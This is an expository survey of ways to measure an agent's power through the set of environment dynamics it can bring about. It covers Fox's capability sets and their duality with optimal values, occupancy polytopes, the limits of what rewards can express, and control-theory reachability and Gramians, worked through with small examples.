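# Measuring an agent's power by the range of environment dynamics it can bring about

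## Two ways to measure an agent, and an example to test them on

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions and so influences what happens around it, such as a person, a chess program, or a robot that collects empty cans. Some agents have more power over their surroundings than others, and researchers measure the difference in two main ways. One is to set a task, score each possible outcome, and see how high a score the agent can reach. The other is to ask what range of things the agent could make happen, which requires no scores.

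The two methods can disagree about which agent is more powerful. One agent may score higher on a task while another can do more things, including some that the first cannot do at all. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter on reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from rewards), contains a small version of this problem in its comparison of two golf clubs on a single hole. Which club is better depends on where the ball lies. The putter sends the ball exactly where the player aims, but only a short way, and never out of sand. The driver sends it much farther but less accurately. From the tee, a player with only a putter needs six strokes, and a player with both clubs needs three. On the green, the putter finishes the hole in one stroke from anywhere, while the driver does so only from very close.

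### Agents, policies and trajectories

An agent's environment is everything outside the agent. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts whatever the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, even a robot's motors or a person's muscles. A robot with a stronger motor is then the same agent in a different environment, so any measure of its power describes the agent and its environment together.

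A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an agent's actions given what it has seen so far. A trajectory is one complete sequence of environment states over the period considered, such as every resting place of the ball from tee to hole. Chance can enter through the policy or the environment, so a policy usually determines only how probable each trajectory is. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the calculation. The probability of a whole history of observations and actions is a product over all its steps. Each step contributes the probability that the environment produces the next observation, given everything so far, multiplied by the probability that the policy then picks the next action. If the observations are the environment's states, adding up the probabilities of histories that differ only in their actions gives a probability distribution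 over trajectories.

The work on capability uses "environment dynamics" to mean that distribution, which describes how the environment unfolds, chance included, when the agent follows a given policy. An agent's capability set contains all the environment dynamics it can bring about with some available policy. *Utilities as Legendre duals of probabilities*, a blog post, describes a proposal by Roy Fox, who calls this set the agent's capability space.

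### Rewards and utilities

Scoring an agent also requires a utility function, which assigns a number to each trajectory. A reward function builds up that number step by step. For example, the can-collecting robot in the textbook chapter earns 1 for each can and loses 3 whenever its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. The expected utility of a policy is the average utility of its trajectories, weighted by their probabilities. The optimal value is the highest expected utility the agent can achieve with any policy available to it.

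Expected utility also covers goals that an agent either meets or misses. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) identifies a goal with the set of trajectories that satisfy it. If those trajectories have utility 1 and all others have utility 0, the expected utility is the probability of meeting the goal.

A scoring rule can express a wide range of preferences under certain conditions. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if preferences between probability distributions obey four axioms, some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the distributions in the same order. Bowling and colleagues show how to turn such a utility into rewards by making each step's reward equal to the change in utility it causes. The reward may then depend on everything that has happened before. Rewards that depend only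 on the latest step require a fifth axiom about how each step discounts what comes after it, and *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) established that for some tasks no reward of this kind exists.

The first four axioms are demanding too. One of them, completeness, requires an agent to prefer one of any two alternatives or be indifferent between them. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) doubt that every goal meets this requirement, and give the example of comparing a walk on the beach with eating breakfast on a single scale. *Utilities as Legendre duals of probabilities* raises a more practical objection. Most of life, unlike games, doesn't come with rewards, and it is extremely hard to design a reward that produces the intended behaviour and leaves no loopholes.

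A capability set avoids all this because describing one doesn't require saying what any trajectory is worth. But a set is not a number, so there may be no obvious way to say which of two sets is larger.

### The precise agent and the noisy agent

The example environment has only three possible complete trajectories, A, B and C. A distribution over trajectories is then three probabilities that add to 1, written here in the order (A, B, C).

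The precise agent can bring about A or B with certainty and can never bring about C. Its basic options are:

- (1, 0, 0), when it goes for A
- (0, 1, 0), when it goes for B

The noisy agent can aim at any of the three. It hits with probability 0.8 and lands on each of the others with probability 0.1, which gives it these options:

- (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), when it aims at A
- (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), when it aims at B
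- (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), when it aims at C

Each agent can also mix its options by choosing among them at random. *Expected Utility Theory* (Heckman and Jagelka, 2019) illustrates mixing with a person who has two lotteries over the same two prizes, one with probabilities (0.4, 0.6) and the other with (0.6, 0.4), and who tosses a fair coin to decide which to play. Before the toss, each prize has probability 0.5. Similarly, the precise agent can bring about (0.5, 0.5, 0) by tossing a fair coin to choose between A and B, and it can reach any other split between the two with a biased coin. A set is convex when it includes all mixtures of its members. Assuming the agents can randomise as they please, both of their capability sets are convex.

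With three outcomes, the possible distributions form a triangle whose corners represent certainty of A, B and C. The precise agent's capability set is the edge from corner A to corner B. The noisy agent's set is a smaller triangle inside the large one, with the same centre and sides seven tenths as long. It contains every distribution that gives each outcome a probability of at least 0.1.

The segment and the small triangle do not touch, because C has probability zero everywhere on the segment and the noisy agent cannot lower C's probability below 0.1. So there is no distribution that both agents can bring about exactly.

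Now score them. The expected utility of a mixture is an average of the expected utilities of its ingredients, so mixing never beats the best basic option, and it is enough to check the corners of each set. Write *u*(A), *u*(B) and *u*(C) for the utilities of the three outcomes. The optimal values are:

- precise agent: the larger of *u*(A) and *u*(B)
- noisy agent: 0.1 × (*u*(A) + *u*(B) + *u*(C)) + 0.7 × the largest of the three

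The second formula holds because every outcome gets probability 0.1 whatever the noisy agent aims at, and the target gets a further 0.7.

| *u*(A) | *u*(B) | *u*(C) | Precise agent | Noisy agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.7 |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.1 |

The precise agent scores higher when A is rewarded, 1 to 0.8, but the noisy agent scores higher when C is rewarded, 0.8 to 0. Neither result shows which agent is more powerful in general, and with a longer list of tasks we would still have to decide which tasks to include and how much each should count.

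The other rows are less obvious. When A and C are worth the same, being able to aim at C gives the noisy agent no advantage, because the precise agent can take A and never miss. If B is worth nothing and A is worth 1, the noisy agent does better only when C is worth more than 1.125. In the last row, C is something to avoid. The precise agent can guarantee that C never happens, while the noisy agent can't get its probability below one in ten. The power to prevent outcomes is easy to overlook when counting the ones an agent can aim at, and here the agent with fewer targets has more of that power.

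### Doing, being able and wanting

Talk of power tends to conflate what an agent does, what it could do and what it wants, which are different kinds of object in the example. What an agent does is a single point in the large triangle, the dynamics of the policy it follows. What it could do is its whole capability set. What it wants, if it wants anything, is a utility function that ranks every point in the large triangle, including points the agent cannot reach. Bowling and colleagues also separate what an agent wants from what it could do. They state goals as preferences over histories without mentioning the environment, which only afterwards limits which histories are possible.

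If the precise agent prefers B and always chooses it, an observer can't distinguish it from an agent that can only bring about B. A tester who rewards A would record a score of 0, although the agent's optimal value on that task is 1. Apart from luck in a small sample, a test score is therefore only a lower limit on what an agent could achieve. It equals the optimal value only if the agent tried to earn the reward and chose its actions well.

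An AI system's performance on a test can depend on its tendencies as well as its abilities. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) imagine a system that has to pick whichever of two pots holds more money, but that also has a liking for red. With $100 in the red pot and $101 in the blue one, even a slight liking for red makes it fail. With $200 in the blue pot, it can like red much more and still succeed, though its ability to compare two sums is the same. They call such tendencies propensities, and in their experiments on language models, estimates of capabilities and propensities together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) supply test materials for 28 propensities and informally describe the contrast as what a system can do versus what it tends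 to do. A tendency need not be a want, though, since a liking for red might be a habit that serves none of the system's goals.

Economists and philosophers had already drawn these distinctions for people. In the 1980s Amartya Sen developed the capability approach, which assesses how well someone's life is going by the valuable things that person is really able to do and be. *Sen's Capability Approach*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard case of two people who are equally undernourished, one because he is fasting and the other because he has no food. Only the one who is fasting has the option to eat. Satisfaction is different from both condition and options, since a person without legs may be delighted with a bicycle but unable to use it for transport.

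Sen's capability set includes only what people have reason to value, while Fox's contains every achievable distribution, trivial or momentous. Sen does not measure freedom by counting options, since the chance to buy a tenth brand of washing powder matters less than the chance to vote. Fox's set can be described without value judgments, but measuring its size will probably require them.

A utility function can be an external statement of the problem a designer wants solved or something represented inside the agent, and the two are easy to confuse. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a paper on agents with limited computing power, defines a utility function over histories of the environment and uses it in the first way. Some agents contain a representation of that function, but many do not need one. Optimal value also uses a utility function as an external measure, so saying that the noisy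 agent has an optimal value of 0.8 for C does not imply that the agent wants C.

The word "could" is harder to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *The Capability Approach*, describes capabilities as what people can achieve if they so choose. That description suits the person who is fasting, who might choose to eat, but it suits a machine built to pursue B less well, because it is unclear what it would mean for the machine to choose A. An agent's capability set depends on which policies count as open to it, and *Utilities as Legendre duals of probabilities* allows limits on information, computation, memory or training to narrow those policies. Adding a limit can shrink the capability set but never enlarge it.

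Of the proposals that follow, Fox's keeps the whole capability set. Control theory has worked-out methods for finding which states a controller can reach, and empowerment measures an agent's influence in bits without using a reward. POWER averages optimal value over many rewards so that no single task decides the result. Goal attainment shifts the focus to what humans can achieve, and the work on language models shows how much of an agent's range can be measured in practice.

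## Fox's proposal: the set of dynamics itself

In 2026 Roy Fox proposed describing an agent's capabilities by its capability set alone, without scores. Fernando Rosas came across the idea that August at *Finding the Frame*, a Reinforcement Learning Conference workshop in Montréal on the field's basic concepts, and explained it in *Utilities as Legendre duals of probabilities*, a post of 23 August. The post also shows that the capability set and the complete list of an agent's optimal values can each be worked out from the other.

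Fox's definition makes three assumptions:

1. The agent is free to choose any policy open to it, and so any of the environment dynamics that those policies produce. (What free choice means for an agent trained to pursue one goal is a separate problem.)
2. The agent can mix its options in any proportions, which makes the set convex.
3. If the agent can get as close as it likes to some dynamics, it can also bring about those dynamics exactly. This makes the set closed, meaning that it contains its own boundary.

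Rosas illustrates the definition with a controlled Markov process, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and the agent's latest action. Suppose a robot faces a stiff door. A push opens it with probability 0.9, waiting leaves it shut, and once open it stays open. The robot has two turns, so the door can open on the first turn, on the second, or not at all. The robot's deterministic policies give these probabilities, in that order:

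- push, and push again if the door is still shut: (0.9, 0.09, 0.01)
- push, then wait: (0.9, 0, 0.1)
- wait, then push: (0, 0.9, 0.1)
- wait twice: (0, 0, 1)

The capability set is the four-sided figure with these corners. The policy controls when the robot pushes but not how the door responds, so no policy is certain to open the door on the first turn.

### From the set to optimal values

The Legendre–Fenchel transform links the set to the scores. It describes a curve by the straight lines that touch it. Legendre introduced it in 1787 and Fenchel extended it in 1949. For a curve *f* that bends upwards, *Convex Duality* defines the transform at slope *m*, written *g*(*m*), as the largest value of *mx* − *f*(*x*) over all *x*. The line *mx* − *g*(*m*) touches the curve at one point and lies below it everywhere else. For example, if *f*(*x*) = *x*² and the slope is 2, the largest value of 2*x*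 − *x*² is 1, at *x* = 1, so the line is 2*x* − 1. Together, the lines for all slopes determine the curve, because at every *x* the highest line meets it.

The same transform works on a capability set *K*. Here *p* is a distribution over trajectories, and *u*·*p* is its expected utility under the utility function *u*. The derivation has three steps.

1. Turn the set into a function. Let *I*(*p*) be 0 if *p* is in *K* and infinity if it is not. This is the indicator function of *K*, and it is convex because *K* is.
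2. Transform the function. For a given utility function *u*, find the largest value of *u*·*p* − *I*(*p*) over all distributions *p*. A distribution outside *K* gives minus infinity, so it never wins. For a distribution inside *K*, nothing is subtracted. The result is the highest expected utility available in *K*, which is the agent's optimal value for *u*. Call it *V*(*u*).
3. Transform again. For a given distribution *p*, find the largest value of *u*·*p* − *V*(*u*) over all utility functions *u*. If *p* is in *K*, no utility function gives more than 0, because *V*(*u*) is at least *u*·*p*, and a utility of zero everywhere gives exactly 0. If *p* is outside *K*, some utility function gives a positive number. Multiplying that function by 1,000 multiplies the number by 1,000, so there is no upper limit and the result is infinity.

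The last step returns the function from the first step. So the agent's optimal values for all utility functions determine which distributions it can bring about.

The derivation needs *K* to be convex and closed only for the claim that some utility function gives a positive number when *p* is outside *K*. That claim is the hyperplane separation theorem, which *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients* (Main and Randour, 2025) uses to study sets of achievable scores. The theorem guarantees that a flat boundary can pass between a closed convex set and any point outside it. In the triangle of distributions over A, B and C, the boundary is a straight line, and the utility function sets its direction. If the set had a dent, there might be no straight line that separates the set from a point in the dent.

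This argument uses utility functions only as labels for tests, but they behave like von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities. In that theory, doubling every utility or adding 5 to each leaves the preferences unchanged. Here, doubling every utility doubles the optimal value and adding 5 to each raises it by 5, so neither change gives new information about the agent. Rosas points out that this result follows from geometry, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's follows from axioms about preferences.

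### When one agent can do everything another can

One agent's capability set includes another's exactly when its optimal value is at least as high for every utility function.

Half of the proof is immediate, because if agent 1 can bring about everything that agent 2 can, it can match agent 2's best performance on any task. For the other half, suppose agent 2 can bring about some dynamics *p* that agent 1 cannot. By the separation theorem, some utility function gives *p* a higher expected utility than anything in agent 1's set, so agent 2 has the higher optimal value on that task. Therefore, if agent 1's optimal value is never lower than agent 2's, agent 1 can bring about everything that agent 2 can. David Blackwell proved a theorem of similar form about sources of information.

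A single task is enough to rule out inclusion. The precise agent has the higher optimal value when only A is rewarded, and the noisy agent does when only C is rewarded, so neither set includes the other. A steadier version of the noisy agent hits its target with probability 0.9 and lands on each of the other outcomes with probability 0.05. Its optimal value is 0.05 times the sum of the three utilities plus 0.85 times the largest. Subtracting the noisy agent's optimal value leaves 0.05 × (3 × the largest utility − the sum of all three). This is never negative, because three numbers cannot add up to more than three times the largest of them, so the steadier agent can do everything the noisy agent can.

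Rosas suggests judging capability by the "size and shape" of the set, but gives no formula for size. Area is a poor measure here because it would rank the noisy agent above the precise agent, which is better at reaching A, reaching B and avoiding C. The noisy agent's set covers 49% of the large triangle, while the precise agent's set is a line segment, which has no area.

### Recovering a set from a few tests

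No distribution in the capability set has an expected utility above the optimal value, so each optimal value confines the set to a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Rosas compares recovering the set from these half-spaces to carving a block of marble with straight cuts.

For the noisy agent, this method gives a set that is far too large. If A is worth 1 and the other outcomes are worth 0, the agent's optimal value is 0.8, so A's probability can never exceed 0.8. The same limit holds for B and C. These three limits cut a small triangle from each corner of the large one, leaving a hexagon with 88% of the area. The hexagon contains (0.5, 0.5, 0), for instance, which the noisy agent cannot bring about because it cannot reduce C's probability to zero.

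Testing how well the agent can avoid each outcome is more informative. If C is worth −1 and the other outcomes are worth 0, the optimal value is −0.1, so the agent cannot reduce C's probability below 0.1. The tests for A and B give the same minimum, and together the three minimums define exactly the noisy agent's triangle. The limits of 0.8 are then redundant, because no outcome's probability can exceed 0.8 when the other two are each at least 0.1.

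The precise agent's optimal value is 0 when only C is rewarded, so C's probability is always zero. This one test narrows the agent's set to exactly the segment between A and B. The avoidance tests, which recover the noisy agent's set perfectly, rule out nothing for the precise agent. It can avoid any one outcome completely, so they show only that probabilities are not negative.

Rosas observes that if the environment has finitely many states and actions and the tester knows its transition probabilities, the capability set is a polytope (a figure with finitely many flat faces), and finitely many well-chosen tests recover it exactly. But choosing those tests requires knowing which way the faces point. If the tester knows the transition probabilities and the agent can use any policy, the tester can calculate the set without running any tests. Tests are most useful when the agent has unknown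 limits of its own, such as a poor memory, but then nobody can say beforehand how many will be enough.

The calculation also grows quickly. If an agent starts in a known state, makes five choices between two actions, and sees one of two possible states after each action, it can face 31 histories when choosing. It therefore has 2³¹ deterministic policies, about two billion.

### What a tester sees

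The recovery goes wrong if a score is below the optimal value. Suppose the noisy agent makes little effort to hit C and scores 0.5. A tester who mistakes this for the optimal value will conclude that C's probability cannot exceed 0.5, and will exclude dynamics that the agent can bring about.

Watching the agent provides another kind of evidence, because the dynamics that result from any policy it follows belong to its capability set. If the agent can mix, the set also contains all mixtures of the dynamics it has already produced. An observer who has seen the noisy agent aim at A and at B often enough to estimate the probabilities knows that the set contains the segment between (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), but doesn't know what happens when the agent aims at C.

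Observed behaviour therefore gives a region that may be too small, and true optimal values give one that may be too large. If the two regions coincide, the tester has found the set.

This matters for using capability sets in AI safety, which is the main reason Rosas is interested in them. A claim that an agent cannot steer the world into some region becomes a geometric claim about the agent's capability set. For example, observing one policy that gives C a probability of 10% refutes the claim that the agent cannot make C more likely than 5%. Establishing that claim by testing requires finding the highest probability the agent can give C, and therefore some assurance that the agent really tried to bring C about. The claim is true of the precise agent but false of the noisy agent, which makes C more likely than 5% even when aiming at something else.

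### Memory, mixtures and limits

By choosing at random among deterministic policies, an agent can achieve things that none of those policies achieves alone. Main and Randour give the example of a commuter who can cycle to work or take a train that a strike may delay, and who wants both a more than 90% chance of arriving within 40 time units and an average journey below 27. No deterministic plan achieves both, but choosing at random between always waiting for the train and trying it twice before cycling does. They also prove that if an agent has *d* different scores, all with finite averages under every policy, it can match any achievable combination of average scores by choosing at random among at most *d* + 1 deterministic policies.

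The agent makes that choice once, at the start, and then sticks to the result. It could instead randomise afresh at every step. By Kuhn's theorem, the two methods are equally powerful for an agent with unlimited memory, but the equivalence does not hold when memory is finite.

A walker who passes two forks in the dark shows how this can make the capability set non-convex. The walker cannot tell the forks apart and remembers nothing, so can choose only the probability *q* of turning left, which is the same at both. The walker turns left twice with probability *q*² and right twice with probability (1 − *q*)². The walker can make either outcome certain but cannot bring about an even mixture of the two, because any *q* between 0 and 1 sometimes produces one turn each way. With *q* = ½, this happens half the time. The capability set is a curve, and most mixtures of its points are not on it.

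A second walker, who tosses a coin before setting out and remembers how it landed, can bring about the even mixture. Suppose this walker can mix all the first walker's policies in this way but gains no other ability. Mixing never raises optimal values, so the two walkers have equal optimal values for every utility function, even though the second can bring about a mixture that the first can't. The inclusion theorem therefore fails without convexity, and the recovery method returns the smallest convex set that contains the curve. Part of that set's boundary is curved, so no finite number of straight cuts recovers even the convex set exactly.

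The assumption about limits matters less. Main and Randour describe an agent that can wait as long as it likes before moving to a target and staying there. One score rewards waiting, but only if the agent eventually reaches the target, and the other rewards time at the target. In both scores, each step counts three quarters as much as the step before. Going straight to the target earns (0, 4), and waiting ten steps first earns about (3.77, 0.23). Longer waits bring the scores arbitrarily close to (4, 0), but waiting forever earns (0, 0) because the agent never reaches the target. Treating this set of scores as closed would therefore credit the agent with (4, 0), which it can't attain.

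### The occupancy polytope

Distributions over whole trajectories are hard to work with in long processes, so reinforcement learning researchers often use a coarser summary, the occupancy measure. It measures how often the agent takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the occupancy of state *s* and action *a* as (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s) π(a | s), where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, P(sₜ = s) is the probability of being in *s* at time step *t*, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks *a* in *s*.

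An agent can be in a state only if it started there or arrived there from some state, so any possible set of frequencies must satisfy one linear equation per state. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) uses these equations, called the Bellman flow equations, to identify the state occupancies that an agent can realise in a fixed environment. These form a convex subset of all conceivable state occupancies. For state-action occupancies, the equations and the requirement that no frequency is negative together define a polytope.

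Return to the robot and its stiff door, now with no deadline and a discount factor of ½. Let *x* be the occupancy of pushing at the shut door and *y* the occupancy of waiting at it. The flow equation for the shut door is

*x* + *y* = 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.1*x* + *y*)

The left side is the total weight of time with the door shut. On the right, the first 0.5 accounts for the door starting shut, and the rest accounts for it staying shut after one push in ten and after every wait. The solutions (*x*, *y*) form a line segment from about (0.526, 0), where the robot always pushes, to (0, 1), where it never pushes. So no policy can get the weight of shut-door time below about 0.526.

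Every point on the segment corresponds to a policy. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the general result: if we consider only states the agent can reach, occupancy measures match one-to-one with stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. The policy's probability of taking an action in a state is that action's occupancy divided by the state's total. Halfway along the segment, at about (0.263, 0.5), the robot pushes on about 34% of turns. A robot that tosses a fair coin at the start to decide whether to push always or never has the same occupancy. Pushing on 50% of turns gives a different one, because averaging occupancies is not the same as averaging action probabilities. The expected total of a step-by-step reward is linear in the occupancies, so finding the best policy means maximising a linear function over a polytope. The same problem stated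 in terms of policies is generally not convex.

If trajectories include actions as well as states, the occupancy polytope keeps only part of the information in the capability set. Every distribution over trajectories has exactly one occupancy measure, but different distributions can share one. The robot that pushes on 34% of turns eventually opens the door with probability 1, while the robot that tosses a coin at the outset leaves it shut forever half the time. Their occupancies are identical, so with this discount, any reward that depends only on the current state and action gives them the same expected total. A utility function on whole trajectories can give them different expected values, for example by assigning 1 if the door ever opens and 0 otherwise.

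Because the flow equations are linear, every occupancy in the polytope equals one fixed occupancy plus a weighted combination of fixed directions. The door example has a single direction, along the segment. With *n* states and *k* actions in each, there are at most *n* × (*k* − 1) directions. They depend on the environment and not on the reward, so someone who has worked them out once can handle a new reward by finding new weights.

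### Behaviour that no reward can single out

Rewards can also specify what an agent should do, but they can never make a point in the interior of a capability set the only optimum. Expected utility changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the triangle. An interior point lies midway between two other points of the set, so its expected utility is the average of theirs and cannot be higher than both. If a designer wants the precise agent to choose A and B equally often, a utility function can at best make A and B worth the same. Then (0.5, 0.5, 0) is optimal, but so is every other split between A and B, including always choosing A.

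*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of rock, paper, scissors, where no Markov reward (one that depends only on the latest step) makes playing all three with equal probability the unique optimal policy. It also identifies which sets of policies can be the optimal ones for some Markov reward. Each such set consists of all the policies that choose only from a list of permitted actions in each state. "Always go in the same direction" fails this condition. If always-left and always-right are both optimal, then both actions must be permitted in every state, so zigzagging is optimal too.

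These two failures have different remedies. A utility function on whole trajectories can require a constant direction by assigning 1 to trajectories that never change direction and 0 to the rest. It still cannot require an even mixture in rock, paper, scissors, because that mixture remains an interior point however much of the history the utility function takes into account.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* treats the question more generally, considering three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ranking of policies, and a partial ranking of trajectories. For each, it finds tasks that no Markov reward captures, and it gives efficient algorithms that either construct a suitable reward or establish that none exists. In one of the two counterexamples that Bowling and colleagues discuss, the acceptable policies are those that take different actions in two states.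 No Markov reward captures this task, for the same reason that none captures the constant direction. They report that a later method of constructing the states avoids this sort of counterexample.

In the other, the designer accepts one policy and rejects a second that differs from it only in a state that neither ever reaches. No Markov reward or utility function on trajectories can rank the first above the second, because the two policies produce exactly the same dynamics and so are the same point in the capability set. Whether this is a defect depends on whether behaviour in circumstances that never arise should count.

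Even some corners are unreachable when a designer can use only certain scores. Main and Randour construct an agent with two scores that discount time at different rates. Staying in a certain state forever earns the agent (1, 2), and no mixture of its other plans earns the same. But no weighted sum of the two scores makes staying the only optimum. Leaving after ten rounds raises the first score by about 0.23 and lowers the second by only 0.002, and the gain grows relative to the loss as the wait gets longer. So if the first score has any positive weight, leaving after a long enough wait is better than staying. If the first score has zero weight, another plan that earns (0, 2) ties with staying, and if the weight is negative, that plan is better.

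A designer can single out interior points by using a nonlinear objective. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) studies agents that maximise a concave function of their occupancy measure, meaning one that curves downwards like a dome. Ordinary reward is the special case in which the function is linear. Other cases include imitation, where the agent is penalised by the squared distance between its occupancy and an expert's, and exploration, where it maximises entropy, a measure of how evenly its time is spread.

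A goal function shaped like a dome with no flat parts has a single highest point over any closed and bounded convex set, and that point can lie in the interior. If the precise agent's goal is to maximise the entropy of the outcome, its only optimum is (0.5, 0.5, 0), with an entropy of 1 bit. With the same goal, the noisy agent's only optimum makes all three outcomes equally likely, with an entropy of about 1.58 bits. Both results can be calculated from the capability sets, which a tester could have recovered using only ordinary rewards.

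## Control theory: which states and behaviours a controller can reach

Control engineers have long studied a narrower version of Fox's question. They calculate which states a machine can reach from a given start in a given time, given a limit on how strongly a controller can act on it. These states form the reachable set, which leaves out how the machine got to each state. It therefore contains less information than a capability set, but it is often much easier to calculate.

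### Kalman's test

In *On the General Theory of Control Systems* (1960), Kalman called a state controllable if some control signal can bring the system from that state to zero in a finite time. A system is completely controllable if all its states are controllable.

There is a simple test for linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the controls. Take a cart on a track with position *x* and velocity *v*. At each step the controller chooses a push *u*, and the next position and velocity are

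*x*′ = *x* + *v*  and  *v*′ = *v* + *u*

A push of 1 adds (0, 1) to the cart's (*x*, *v*) after one step. After two steps, the same push adds (1, 1), because the extra velocity has moved the cart. These two vectors are the columns of the test matrix. Its rank, the number of independent directions among the columns, is 2, since neither is a multiple of the other. The state also has two components, so the cart is completely controllable.

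Kalman's example of an uncontrollable system has two identical components that respond to the same signal. The signal always moves them in the same proportion, so from zero the system can reach only states on a single line.

Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, showed that an invertible linear change of coordinates, such as a switch from metres to feet, doesn't affect whether a system is controllable. But controllability can depend on when the controller can act. A constant push on a frictionless spring, lasting exactly one oscillation, leaves the spring in the state it started in. A controller that can change its push only once per oscillation therefore has no control over the spring's state at the moments when it changes the push, although one that can change its push at any time has complete control.

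### What the test leaves out

The rank test assumes that the controller can push as hard as necessary. Suppose a quantity doubles at every step and the controller can add or subtract at most 1. The system passes the test, but the controller can bring the quantity back to zero only if it starts between −1 and 1. At 1, the strongest correction only holds it there, and above 1 it keeps growing despite any correction. Kalman's 1960 paper gives the general result that a limit on the push restricts recovery only in the parts of a system that grow by themselves. The cart has no such part, so even a weak motor can eventually bring it to rest at zero from any state.

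A weaker motor reduces the range of states a controller can reach when time and effort are limited. Suppose the cart starts at rest at position zero, and the controller gives it two pushes, *u*₁ and *u*₂, whose squares add up to at most 1. The cart ends at position *u*₁ with velocity *u*₁ + *u*₂. The permitted pairs of pushes form a disc of area π, and the reachable states form a slanted ellipse of the same area. If the motor is half as strong, the ellipse is half as long in every direction and its area is π/4, even though both carts are completely controllable.

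The controllability Gramian is a matrix that measures the difference. Each push contributes the matrix *bb*ᵀ, where *b* is the vector that a push of 1 adds to the final state, and the Gramian is the sum of these matrices. In the two-step cart, *b* is (1, 1) for the early push and (0, 1) for the late one, so the Gramian *W* has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Its determinant is 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1, and the area of the ellipse is π times the square root of the determinant. Halving the motor's strength divides every entry of *W* by 4 and the determinant by 16. *Analytical Expression and Deconstruction of the Volume of the Controllability Ellipsoid* (2020) uses the same limit on total squared effort for systems with any number of state variables.

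The Gramian also gives the least total squared effort needed to reach a state *z*, which is *z*ᵀ*W*⁻¹*z*. For the cart, this is 2*x*² − 2*xv* + *v*². Moving one unit and stopping takes a push of 1 and an equal push back, a total squared effort of 2, which exceeds the limit of 1. With three steps, the controller can push by 0.5, coast, and brake by 0.5, which reduces the total to 0.5. The extra step also raises the reachable area from π to about 2.45π.

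Summers, Cortesi and Lygeros (2014), in *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks*, compare several ways to reduce a Gramian to one number. The determinant gives the volume of the reachable set, the trace reflects average control over all directions, and the smallest eigenvalue reflects the direction that is hardest to control. The rank gives only the number of dimensions the controller can influence. Summers and colleagues warn that controllability alone can mislead. An earlier method counted the nodes a controller must drive directly to make a whole network controllable. It implied that gene networks need many such nodes, which seemed to contradict biologists' findings on reprogramming cells.

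They also prove that each new actuator increases the logarithm of the volume by less when more actuators are already in place. An engineer who keeps adding whichever actuator increases the logarithm most will therefore achieve at least 63% of the largest increase possible with that number of actuators.

These numbers can rank two machines differently, and whether they do can depend on the units. Suppose machine P can move 4 units in position or 0.5 in velocity, and machine Q can move 1 in either. P's ellipse has twice the area of Q's, but Q can move farther in its hardest direction, 1 unit against 0.5. If we record velocity in a unit one tenth as large, P's limits become 4 and 5, and Q's become 1 and 10. P can now move farther in its hardest direction, 4 units against 1. Both areas grow tenfold, so P's is still twice Q's.

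Area can therefore compare two carts, provided both use the same state variables and units, but it can't compare a cart with a heater. As with the precise agent, it is also zero for any set confined to a line. (The Gramian has a further use, in calculating how much information a controller's actions can carry to later states, which is the subject of empowerment.)

### From states to behaviours

Jan Willems's behavioural approach to control theory starts from whole trajectories. *The Behavioral Approach as a Paradigm for Modelling Interconnected Systems* (Trentelman and Willems, 2003) describes a model as an "exclusion law" that rules out some of the conceivable trajectories. The remaining trajectories make up the system's behaviour. The cart's behaviour over ten steps consists of every sequence of positions, velocities and pushes that obeys its two equations. In this approach, a system is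 controllable if it can switch, perhaps after a delay, from any trajectory in its behaviour to any other.

Attaching a controller to a system adds a second law to the system's own, leaving only the trajectories that satisfy both. The controller does not have to read sensors or calculate anything. A shock absorber, for example, controls a car's motion just by linking force to movement.

Willems and Trentelman (2002), in *Synthesis of Dissipative Systems Using Quadratic Differential Forms*, worked out which restricted behaviours a controller can produce. Their theorem covers linear systems whose laws do not change over time. It separates the variables that matter to the designer from the control variables, which are the only ones the controller touches, and it uses two behaviours of the variables that matter:

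- The plant behaviour *P* contains every trajectory that is possible without a controller.
- The hidden behaviour *N* contains every trajectory that is possible while the control variables stay at zero.

Some controller produces a given linear, time-invariant behaviour *K* if and only if *N* ⊆ *K* ⊆ *P*. *K* must lie within *P* because a controller can only remove trajectories. *K* must contain *N* because the trajectories in *N* can occur while the control variables stay at zero, which a linear controller always allows.

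For example, suppose a heating controller senses and acts on only the sum of two rooms' deviations from their target temperatures. It can force the sum to zero, but it cannot prevent one room from being 5 degrees too hot while the other is 5 degrees too cold. If the hidden behaviour includes an unacceptable trajectory, no controller connected in this way can rule it out. If a controller can instead sense and act on each room separately, the hidden behaviour contains only the trajectory in which both deviations stay at zero, so this controller can produce every behaviour that the first one can, and more.

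The range of behaviours between *N* and *P* corresponds to a capability set, with a behaviour for each controller instead of a distribution for each policy. A large plant behaviour doesn't imply a powerful controller, because the hidden behaviour may be nearly as large. *Stability, Contraction, and Controllers for Affine Systems* (2026) extends the theorem to linear systems with constant offsets. For these systems, testing whether a controller can produce a behaviour requires two checks, each of whether all of one system's trajectories belong to another.

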